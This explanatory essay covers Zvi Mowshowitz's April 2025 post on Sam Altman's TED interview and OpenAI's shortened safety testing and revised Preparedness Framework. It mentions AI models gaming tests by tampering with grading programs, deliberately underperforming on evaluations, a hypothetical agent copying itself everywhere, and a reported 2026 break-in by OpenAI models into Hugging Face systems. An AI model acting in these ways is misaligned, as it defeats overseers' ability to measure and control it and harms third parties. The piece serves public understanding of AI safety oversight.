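# Zvi Mowshowitz on Sam Altman's TED interview and OpenAI's shortened safety testing (April 2025)

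## The post, its author and how AI models are tested before release

"OpenAI #13: Altman at TED and OpenAI Cutting Corners on Safety Testing" is an essay that Zvi Mowshowitz published on 15 April 2025 on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. It is about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 11 April, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI now gave testers days, rather than the months it once allowed, to look for dangers in a new model before release. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relayed the newspaper's findings that day. Chris Anderson, the head of the conference organisation TED, interviewed Altman on the same day, and The Singju Post has published a full transcript.

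Mowshowitz describes his blog as primarily about AI. He usually publishes five posts a week, including a long round-up of AI news, and writes often about catastrophic and existential risk, the possibility that AI kills people on a vast scale or ends humanity's control over its own future. The round-ups replaced a weekly post on COVID. In *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, he recalled that readers were eager for the switch, while his own reaction was closer to dread. The round-ups were still running on 12 November 2026, when *AI #194* (2026) covered new models, deepfakes, computer security and other topics. He also writes a numbered series solely about OpenAI. The April 2025 post was the thirteenth, and *OpenAI #16* followed about a year later.

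He usually quotes other people's reporting at length and comments on it. He considers himself a journalist, but he warns readers that he works quickly, cannot check every fact and often corrects posts after they appear. His April 2025 post therefore relies on the Financial Times for its facts about OpenAI's testing and adds his judgement of them.

The post's opening sentence, reproduced by the aggregator Bored Reading, lists three items of news: the Financial Times article, a court brief by former OpenAI employees supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit over the company's change of structure, and Altman's "very good" TED interview. Although Mowshowitz praises the interview, he objects to many of Altman's answers as he goes through it topic by topic, from OpenAI's shortage of computing power to copyright, the race between AI companies and whether power has corrupted Altman. On copyright, for example,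 he complains that Anderson asked repeatedly about consent and payment for artists and never got a straight reply. He sides with Altman on some points, such as OpenAI's looser restrictions on image generation. After a short passage on the brief, the post ends with safety testing, which Mowshowitz says nobody can do properly in a matter of days, however good they are.

### From training to release

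Pre-deployment testing checks a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before the public can use it. Developers need these tests because a language model's abilities emerge from training on enormous quantities of text and other data rather than being programmed in, so developers find out what the model can do largely by trying it out.

In April 2025 no global standard governed the tests. OpenAI followed its own rules and voluntary commitments, including one that it and more than a dozen other companies had made to the White House in 2023. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told The Washington Post in a July 2024 article that outsiders had no meaningful assurance that companies faithfully followed their internal policies.

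Testing starts during training, when the developer periodically saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Testers usually need a checkpoint before the final version exists, and the developer may keep improving the model while they work, so the version they test can differ from the one the public gets. A tight schedule makes this worse, because if the final version is ready only a few days before launch, testers must either rely on an earlier checkpoint or rush their tests of the last one. Relying on an earlier checkpoint can be defensible if it is recent and its results are far enough below the danger threshold to leave room for late improvements. Without that margin, the developer releases the model with late gains in ability that nobody has measured.

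The next step is to run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as help with a biological weapon or act deceptively. OpenAI's staff run some of them, and external testers, who are people or organisations outside the company with early access to the model, run others. Two of the best-known external testers are METR, which studies how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research, which looks for deception and scheming. A computer can mark some evaluations quickly, but others depend on human specialists, or on software that lets the model use a web browser or write and run programs.

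Lack of time is probably the most harmful problem here, because failing a test proves little about a model. It may succeed later, once the tester has found a better way to put the question or given it a better tool. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and one of them told the Financial Times that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months; the blogger Bernie Goldbach transcribed the article in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025). This is one anonymous recollection, without detail on the capabilities, but METR gave a similar warning about its own work. Architecture & Governance's *Safety Versus Profits* quotes METR's note on o3 and o4-mini, two models that OpenAI released the day after Mowshowitz's post. METR had spent only three weeks on them and thought that more thorough evaluations would probably reveal further capabilities or risks.

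A high score can also be misleading, because the model may have exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, for instance by tampering with the program that marks its work. This is called reward hacking. To catch it, testers have to read through what the model did, and a team with a few days will read less of it.

In fine-tuned testing, the developer gives a model extra training on specialist data, such as virology, and then tests it to estimate the worst that someone could do with it. An ordinary evaluation may understate that risk, since the standard model might refuse a request or lack knowledge that a determined person could supply. The method is expensive. It requires outside experts, purpose-built data sets, the company's own engineers and computing power, according to the Financial Times article that Goldbach transcribed. Most of these have to be in place before the tests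 begin, which makes the method hard to fit into a hurried release. On 16 April, the same week as the post, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had revised its safety rules, and that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, objected that they no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall to see the rules updated.

Those rules are the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to measure severe risks and decide which safeguards a model needs before release. When OpenAI launched the effort, it defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. The original framework, of December 2023, graded each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed a model's release only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place. A high enough grade also affects development. After two OpenAI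 models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have reached the category for which OpenAI's policy required it to temporarily stop work on them.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group compares the results with the framework. It receives a scorecard of risks and advises the company's leaders on whether anything must change. The group also needs time, because if the scorecard arrives just before a launch, its members can still object but can hardly ask for another round of tests without delaying a date that the company's engineers, customers and publicity are already planned around.

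OpenAI normally publishes a system card with the model. This report describes the safety tests and their results. Outsiders depend on it to judge whether the tests were any good, so rushing this last step harms them.

OpenAI does not expect to find every fault before release. Under its policy of iterative deployment, it releases successive models and learns about safety from how people use them. This works reasonably well for faults that show up early and do limited harm, such as rude or silly answers, because the company can fix them within days. It is a much weaker defence against a model that can help to make a weapon, because the first clear evidence from its use could be an attack.

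### OpenAI's money, its departing safety staff and the GPT-4o tests

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had a great deal of money at stake in its releases. On 31 March, the company announced in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) that it had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion and that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Exactly a year later, OpenAI (2026) announced another round at a valuation of $852 billion.

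Over the same period, OpenAI had lost many of the people who worried most about safety. In July 2023 it had set up a "superalignment" team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to prevent existential risks from far more advanced AI. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cites sources who said the team never got it. In a later New Yorker investigation, which Mowshowitz quotes, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said its real share was between one and two per cent. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's remaining members to other parts of the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, said safety work had been rushed to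 meet shipping dates.

Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers* that a group of current and former employees of the two companies published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI on 4 June 2024. The group wanted AI companies to release employees from confidentiality agreements so that employees could warn regulators and the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, an organiser who used to work in OpenAI's governance division, accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

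There was little public evidence at that point. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo, that some employees believed Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its search engine Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer added that the agreements employees had signed might explain why they said so little. Later reporting appears to support the complaint. According to the New Yorker investigation that Mowshowitz quotes, Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT to users in India without first finishing a required safety review. This seems to be the same incident. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the requirement "was kind of completely ignored".

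The Washington Post's July 2024 article was more concrete, and it is the closest precedent for what the Financial Times reported nine months later. It covered GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and which was the company's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. The tests took a single week, and employees complained about it. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

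A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave the company's side and described how the team prepared for a short testing period. In April he had agreed with the leadership, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

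The two sides agree on how long the tests took, and the OpenAI employee who defended them conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". They disagree on whether a week was enough, as he said it was. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and had held back some audio and visual features for further safety work. Nobody in the article claimed that GPT-4o turned out to be dangerous, and the employees who complained had expected it to pass. They objected that the company had treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought. The preparations answer part of that complaint, but the fallback plan could protect the public only if a week was long enough for an alarming result to appear, and testers had reportedly needed two months to find some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities.

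The preparedness team member said that OpenAI was rethinking its whole approach and had concluded internally, "Let's not do it again." Held said that the company had committed to allowing more time in future. Eleven months after GPT-4o's launch, the Financial Times reported that some testers of o3 were getting less than a week.

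## The report that safety testing had fallen from months to days

Cristina Criddle based her Financial Times article on accounts from eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. Her anonymous sources include a person who was testing o3, someone who had tested GPT-4 and a former member of OpenAI's technical staff. The article criticizes OpenAI for giving testers too little time, largely failing to keep its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models, and testing checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI responded to all three criticisms, mostly by defending what it did rather than denying it.

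### Time, fine-tuning and checkpoints

The complaint about time was that some of o3's testers got only a few days, whereas GPT-4's had six months. The eight people also said that the tests had become less thorough, and that OpenAI put too little time and money into finding and reducing risks. The person testing o3 said that demand was making OpenAI hurry just as its models were becoming easier to turn into weapons, and called this "a recipe for disaster". OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

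Both sides therefore accept that testing had become shorter. But comparing months with days is somewhat unfair, because it sets the longest period against the shortest. METR had three weeks with o3, and GPT-4o's tests took one week in May 2024, so most of the reduction came well before o3.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who by then led the non-profit AI Futures Project, told the newspaper that no regulation required companies to tell the public about "all the scary capabilities" of their models. He expected companies to keep making models more capable because they were under so much pressure to race each other. The European Union's AI Act was due to require safety tests of the most powerful models later that year.

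In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on versions of a model fine-tuned for each particular misuse, with no safeguards in place. It would repeat them as often as necessary, including whenever a model's effective computing power more than doubled. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done such fine-tuning only in a limited way, on an older and less capable model, and had never reported how newer models such as o1 and o3-mini would score if fine-tuned. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning, that its methods were the best it could manage and that it described them openly in its reports.

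One of those reports, on o3-mini, supports the newspaper's account. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI mentions there that GPT-4o could solve a certain biological task after fine-tuning, but gives no such result for any newer model. The lack of an agreed recipe does not explain this, because OpenAI was willing to use one on GPT-4o and could have tried the same one on o1, unless models that reason at length before answering need a different method.

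Steven Adler praised the original promise. He told the Financial Times that the public deserved to know if OpenAI was not keeping it, because without such tests OpenAI and other companies could be underestimating the worst risks of their models. He makes the case at more length in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, where he writes that no other company had promised as much. He says only that OpenAI's public reports do not make clear whether it followed through, and OpenAI may have run tests that it never published.

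The last complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then kept improving the model before release. Its own safety reports refer to "near-final" versions. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched, but the former member of its technical staff called it bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. If its automated tests are quick enough to shorten the whole timetable, OpenAI could settle this fairly easily by running them again on the final version and publishing both sets of scores.

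### The framework of 15 April

Four days after the article, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. When a journalist asked about the article that day, a spokesperson pointed to the new document. The spokesperson insisted that the company's safety practices were still rigorous and suggested that talk of reduced testing was unfair.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does little to answer the complaint about time, since it sets no minimum testing period. Every model it covers must go through automated "scalable evaluations", which measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, can then check the automated results. However, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model needs a deep dive, and it may recommend no further action if the automated scores stay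 below levels set in advance. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that it relies on automation because it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its tests have to keep up with "this faster cadence". OpenAI had given the Financial Times the same defence, which the framework made policy.

The new version also dropped or loosened several of the old commitments:

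| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned testing | For each kind of misuse | Mentioned only as an example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release |
| Independent checks | Outside auditors review the evaluations | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a model warrants it, where available and feasible |
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Outside the framework |
| Safety drills | At least once a year | Lower priority |
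| Release | Only at "medium" risk or below, with safeguards in place | "High" capability allowed with sufficient safeguards |

The change to fine-tuned testing bears most directly on the article. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can train it further. OpenAI now commits to testing a version that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, using the best tools available, and to adjusting the method to the access an attacker would have. Considering access makes some sense, because a person who can only send questions to OpenAI's servers cannot retrain the model on virology. But a thief who stole the weights could, and fine-tuned tests would also give early warning of what the next model might do without fine-tuning.

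Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Adler's complaint that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". By "quietly" he meant that OpenAI had left the change out of its list of changes, according to Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety*. He was right. In the closest of the list's twelve entries, OpenAI says only that it will "consider a range of techniques" when it tests for the worst case. OpenAI therefore dropped this promise within days of a report that it was not keeping it, and a reader who relied on the company's summary would not have known.

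The removal of persuasion drew more comment. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. One safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable, since persuasion is hard to test before release. Mowshowitz disagreed in a later post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He argued that people might be unable to undo the harm from a very persuasive model, because it could persuade them not to try.

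Mowshowitz was less troubled by the new rule on release. He called it a large retreat but concluded that it changed little in practice, since both versions let OpenAI release a dangerous model once safeguards had reduced the risk. He questioned whether the safeguards would work.

Another new clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a system with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

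Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. Adler described similar pressure during his time there in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He recalled that when another developer allowed some use of its models without a particular guardrail, this was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too. He understood the reasoning, since the extra harm may be small once another company has taken the step, but he feared that companies would keep undercutting each other.

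Mowshowitz was fairly sympathetic to the clause. He particularly liked that OpenAI would have to announce any adjustment, and wanted it to name the rival as well. But he worried that two companies could each claim the other was reckless. The clause covers safeguards, not the length of tests, so it cannot justify giving testers less time.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the document as a whole "clearly better" than the old one and more sensibly organised, but also vague and "totally inadequate", especially on the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. When OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on Californian and European law in May 2026, it still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

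### Whether days can be enough

Mowshowitz published his post about the Financial Times article on the day the new framework came out. He says proper testing is impossible in days because people need time to think, probe a model, adapt to what they find and build tools that show what it can do. He also doubts that OpenAI's newer procedures would catch the problems that matter most. He thinks OpenAI's early release decisions were very good, and finds it perverse that the company spent many months on them when its models were less dangerous and now moves faster.

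"Impossible" is too strong a word for some tests. If OpenAI already has a good set of questions about a known danger, a computer can ask a new model those questions and grade the answers within hours. Mowshowitz's argument is much stronger when nobody knows yet which questions to ask.

A made-up example shows roughly how much time matters in that case. Suppose that a model has one dangerous ability, and that testers need 60 days on average to find it, with the same chance of success each day. The 60-day figure is based on the GPT-4 tester's recollection of two months but is otherwise arbitrary. The chance of finding the ability within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/60), or about 11% in 7 days, 22% in 15 days and 95% in 180 days, roughly the time GPT-4's testers had.

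OpenAI replied, in effect, that automation lets it test more in a day than it used to. Mowshowitz does not answer this in his April post, though it deserves an answer because faster tests can make up for lost time. If the tests in the example were three times as fast, 15 days would do the work of 45, and the chance of finding the ability would rise from 22% to about 53%. To match the original 180 days, the tests would have to be twelve times as fast, or about 26 times as fast if they had to finish in a week. Extra people would also help, since twelve equally good teams working independently for 15 days would do as well as one team in 180. However, OpenAI has not said how much faster its tests became, and the newspaper's sources said that it had cut resources as well as time.

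The example probably overstates how much automation helps, because it treats all searching as alike. Automated tests speed up the search for abilities that somebody has already thought to test for, but they help much less with abilities that nobody has yet learned to draw out. OpenAI concedes part of this in the framework, which treats any single round of capability tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may later prove able to do.

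OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides later evidence. It describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, during which staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned before restoring limited access. More days of running the old evaluations would probably not have revealed these failures, which OpenAI found because people were using the model. This is close to Mowshowitz's point about probing and adapting, although OpenAI concludes that iterative deployment is valuable.

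In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepted that automated evaluations were inevitable, given how much there is to test. But he thought it very unwise to rely on them alone when a model might be near a danger threshold, partly because the model might deliberately do badly on a test. He wanted OpenAI to be generous with deep dives, which the framework leaves to the Safety Advisory Group's discretion. This seems a better position than his earlier one, because OpenAI could test models quickly when they are clearly far below the threshold and take more time when a mistake would be dangerous.

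In his April post, Mowshowitz says that testing a version different from the one released is even more impossible than testing in days. That overstates the problem when the tested version is a recent checkpoint that scores well below the danger threshold. If the launch date is fixed, his two complaints also conflict, because waiting for the final version leaves testers less time. OpenAI can address both only by finishing the model earlier or launching it later.

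### DeepSeek and the rush

Mowshowitz partly blames the hurry on the reaction to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. He considers R1 impressive for its cost, but says that DeepSeek was always many months behind the leading companies and that people hugely understated its relative costs. He thinks the resulting panic pushed OpenAI to bring releases forward to show that it and America were still ahead. He compares the mood to the "missile gap" of John F. Kennedy's time, the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in missiles.

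The Financial Times supports only the general part of Mowshowitz's explanation. Its sources blamed "competitive pressures", but the article names Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the rivals. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, does mention DeepSeek and new Chinese competition, but doesn't attribute the point to any of the eight people. The rush over GPT-4o also came about eight months before R1, so the panic over DeepSeek may have made the rushing worse but cannot have started it.

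The remedy would also depend on the cause. If the main cause were a misreading of DeepSeek, better-informed commentary might relieve the pressure, but it would do little about the real competition from Google and xAI. The day after Mowshowitz's post, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for the most advanced models in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, so that a company would not fall behind by being careful.

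## What Altman said at TED and how Mowshowitz judged it

Altman spoke at TED on the day the Financial Times article appeared, but Anderson never asked about it and may not have seen it. Anderson still spent much of the interview on safety, so Altman defended OpenAI's testing without having to answer the article's specific complaints. He cited the Preparedness Framework twice, first when Anderson asked whether OpenAI checks its models for severe risks and later when Anderson asked about red lines. Altman did not say how long the checks took or who did them.

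### Fear, track records and agents

Anderson asked Altman what was the scariest thing he had seen inside the company. In The Singju Post's transcript, Altman answers that there had been "moments of awe", but that OpenAI was not hiding a conscious model or one capable of improving itself. After listening to the clip, Mowshowitz decided that the question was only about the abilities of new models, so the answer could be true. He thought it ought to be false, given what those models could do, and attributed Altman's calm to a failure to recognize what he was seeing. Altman's denial covers only consciousness and self-improvement, and leaves open the more ordinary possibility that a model could help somebody with a weapon.

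When Anderson asked how many people had left the safety team and why, Altman didn't know the number. He said there were different views about AI safety and pointed to OpenAI's track record with a product that about a tenth of the world used. Anderson replied that the record was not really the issue, because AI's power was growing exponentially and people feared they might "wake up one day and the world is ending". He wanted to know that OpenAI could shut things down quickly. Altman agreed this mattered and said the company learned to build safe systems by releasing them "while the stakes are relatively low".

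Anderson made the stronger argument in this exchange. A series of harmless releases is weak evidence about the safety of a model that can do something no earlier model could, and Altman did not explain how OpenAI would know when the stakes were no longer low.

They then turned to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Anderson had tried to book a restaurant with Operator, an OpenAI agent, but backed out when it required his credit card. Altman recalled that he once refused to put his card number on the internet because his parents had convinced him that someone would steal it. Even so, he called agents "the most interesting and consequential safety challenge we have yet faced". He argued that safety and capability were becoming the same thing and that "a good product is a safe product", since nobody will use an agent that might empty their bank account.

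That holds when the customer is the one who gets hurt, but not when the customer wants the harm or a third party suffers it. Anderson gave such a case next, in which one person tells an agent to spread hatred online and the agent decides to copy itself everywhere to do it. Altman fell back on the Preparedness Framework. The later break-in at Hugging Face also hurt a third party, which customers' distrust could not have protected in advance.

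Mowshowitz agreed that agents need to be far more robust than chatbots, and for most purposes he would take a fairly dumb, safe agent over a cleverer one. But he focused on the words "yet faced". Altman had just said that AI would go far beyond human abilities. Mowshowitz reasoned that if agents clicking around the internet were the hardest safety problem OpenAI had faced, it was not yet facing the ones that mattered most.

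### Outside testing, slowing down and the summit

Altman had once proposed to the US Senate that a new agency license AI development. When asked whether he still supported the idea, he said he had "learned more about how the government works" and no longer thought it was quite the right policy. He still wanted outside safety testing for very advanced models, perhaps under a framework the companies put together themselves. He returned to the subject unprompted to say that society needed rigorous tests and a way for everybody to understand what companies were releasing. Mowshowitz appreciated that Altman was open about backing away from the proposal, but did not believe the reason he gave.

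The most useful question here would have been about the Financial Times article. Altman supported outside testing in principle on the day the newspaper reported how little time testers were getting. Four days later, OpenAI's new framework let the company decide when a model warranted such testing.

Altman came closest to answering the article when Anderson asked about slowing down. Anderson cited a TED talk by Tristan Harris, who had argued that the problem was the developers' shared belief that a race was inevitable. Altman replied that companies hold things back all the time because they are unsafe or don't work. He said that the track record mattered, and implied that if OpenAI were rushing, its products would have shown all sorts of problems.

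This is a poor defence against the complaint about testing, because most releases would go well even if nobody tested them. Hurried tests make a company more likely to miss a rare, serious danger. Altman had also said earlier that ChatGPT's growth had left his teams "exhausted and stressed". His only comment on DeepSeek, which Mowshowitz blames for much of the hurry, was that its launch had not seemed to affect ChatGPT's growth. Altman could be right about that and still have brought releases forward in response, so the remark neither supports nor refutes Mowshowitz's explanation.

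Altman called the idea of a "crazy race" a caricature and said he thought all the companies cared a lot about safety. Mowshowitz wondered whether Altman meant only everyday safety. The only change Altman described in detail was letting users of the new image model make more violent or offensive pictures.

Anderson finally proposed a small summit of ethicists, technologists and heads of AI companies to agree on safety limits. Mowshowitz reports that Altman said he would of course attend, but the transcript contains no such answer. In it, Altman said he was "much more interested" in what OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users wanted than in what elites decided in a room. Anderson objected that those users might not be able to see where the next step leads. Altman said he hoped AI could help people be wiser by asking them to consider how their wishes would affect others.

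Mowshowitz called this an absurd way to describe trying to solve an extremely difficult technical problem. He suspected Altman either thought the problem was easy or wanted the audience to forget about it. He also pointed out that if people rely on a sufficiently capable AI for wisdom, the AI, or whoever directs it, will in effect make the decision. His first objection seems right. Users can say whether they want an image model to draw a fight, which was Altman's example, but no survey, however large, can establish whether a model could help make a pathogen.

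Mowshowitz was sympathetic on some points. He supported the looser image rules and would have loosened them further. He was not convinced by the case for slowing down just to give people time to adapt, and thought companies could take more responsibility and listen more to the public without losing speed. He also defended military work. Altman had declined to rule out helping the Pentagon with AI weapons, though he did not expect to do so in the foreseeable future. Mowshowitz expected that he would and did not mind, because he thinks the danger lies in building highly capable AI at all, and that America would fall behind if it refused to arm itself with it. One reader replied that this sounded like the argument that guns don't kill people.

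### The Ring of Power and the nonprofit

About 35 minutes in, Anderson showed a picture of the Ring of Power from *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts whoever wears it. Elon Musk had claimed that it had corrupted Altman. Anderson said that one could allege the same of Musk. Altman asked for an example of what he had done. Anderson offered OpenAI's move towards a for-profit model, but said he did not think wealth was Altman's motive. Altman said that power felt "shockingly the same as before", and the conversation moved on to his son.

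Mowshowitz thought Anderson had held back, and complained that other coverage had skipped the exchange almost entirely. He gave eight examples of his own, some of which withstand scrutiny much better than others.

Two of them concern the company's structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and later moved its business into a company that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' profits. By April 2025 it wanted to become a full for-profit. Mowshowitz wrote that Altman, who had claimed to hold no equity, was now due to receive a lot of it. He also called the plan an outright theft of much of the nonprofit's assets, arguably the second biggest theft in history, and said it would leave the nonprofit as little more than a marketing and sales department for OpenAI.

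The former employees made a calmer case against the same plan in their brief. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked the court on 11 April 2025 to let them be heard, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025) also counts "a dozen" signatories, though Mowshowitz counts 11. They included Steven Adler, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, all of whom had other complaints about OpenAI's approach to safety. The group argued that taking control away from the nonprofit "would fundamentally violate its mission". According to The Decoder, they also believed that the nonprofit structure had been essential for attracting staff who cared about safety.

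The court rejected the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then at issue. By then, several of its signatories had joined an open letter against the restructuring. Fortune covered the letter less than two weeks after the brief.

OpenAI changed course in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Mowshowitz was unimpressed. Bored Reading lists his later post, "OpenAI Claims Nonprofit Will Retain Nominal Control". The restructuring went through that October, after long negotiations with state officials. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had won concessions to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and to put safety first.

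The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, ended up with about 26% of the company. A special Class N share lets it control the company's board even if it sells that stake, according to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. It is doubtful how independent that control is. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page that critics of the deal published a year after the deal, only two of the Foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the company's board. One is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in the agreement with California.

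Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which shows about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. The Foundation had started that year with about $14 million on hand. It awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025, and its priorities include disease research and reducing the harms of AI. These do not look like the activities of a sales department, although the grants are tiny relative to the assets.

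But the charge of theft depends on what the Foundation gave up, not on the $167 billion it has. Under the old structure, once investors had reached their cap, further profits belonged to the nonprofit. With a 26% stake, it now gets 26 cents of each extra dollar. The nonprofit therefore probably did well out of the deal if OpenAI ends up moderately profitable, and very badly if OpenAI becomes as profitable as its founders once imagined. In April 2026, Mowshowitz still called the deal the second largest theft in human history, while conceding that the capped structure could not have lasted in practice. "Theft" is too strong for a deal that two states' attorneys general reviewed and allowed, but his complaint that investors received the profits above the cap in exchange for nothing is serious.

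The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not rule on whether the company had betrayed its nonprofit origins, as Fortune (2026) points out. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, and accused Altman and his deputy of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to the for-profit structure. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

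Mowshowitz put Musk's objection first in his list, but a year later he judged Altman's version of his falling-out with Musk to be the more accurate one.

The prediction about equity has not come true in the form he gave it. Altman says he has no direct stake in OpenAI, though he confirmed at the trial that he has an indirect one through the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). His other investments raise a different problem. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a list, shown in court, of his holdings in businesses that have dealt with OpenAI. State attorneys general have accused him of self-dealing, and a congressional investigation is under way. Within days of OpenAI's confidential filing to go public, 42 state attorneys general were also investigating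 the company's user safety, data practices and child protection, as Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*.

### The board, the departures and the promised computing power

Altman had said for years that it was important that the board could fire him. The board fired him in November 2023, and he was back within days. Mowshowitz's third charge is that Altman led a rebellion and threatened to rebuild the company inside Microsoft, and so proved that the board could not remove him.

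Testimony at the trial supports Mowshowitz's account of why the board acted. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said the cause was a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single event. Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" (Click2Houston, 2026). *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever also said he later backed Altman's return to save the company. As the headline suggests, Altman rejected the accusation.

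Altman says he was ready to accept his dismissal until others fought it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker investigation makes that hard to believe. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Altman describes setting up "a sort of government-in-exile" at his house and says his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. OpenAI later commissioned an inquiry into his conduct but never released a report.

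The fourth charge is that Altman then purged his enemies. Most of what Mowshowitz describes is senior people deciding one by one that they could achieve little inside OpenAI and resigning, so "purged" is the wrong word for it. There is some evidence that the company made their work harder, though. Five people familiar with the superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that the team's trouble getting computing power grew worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal.

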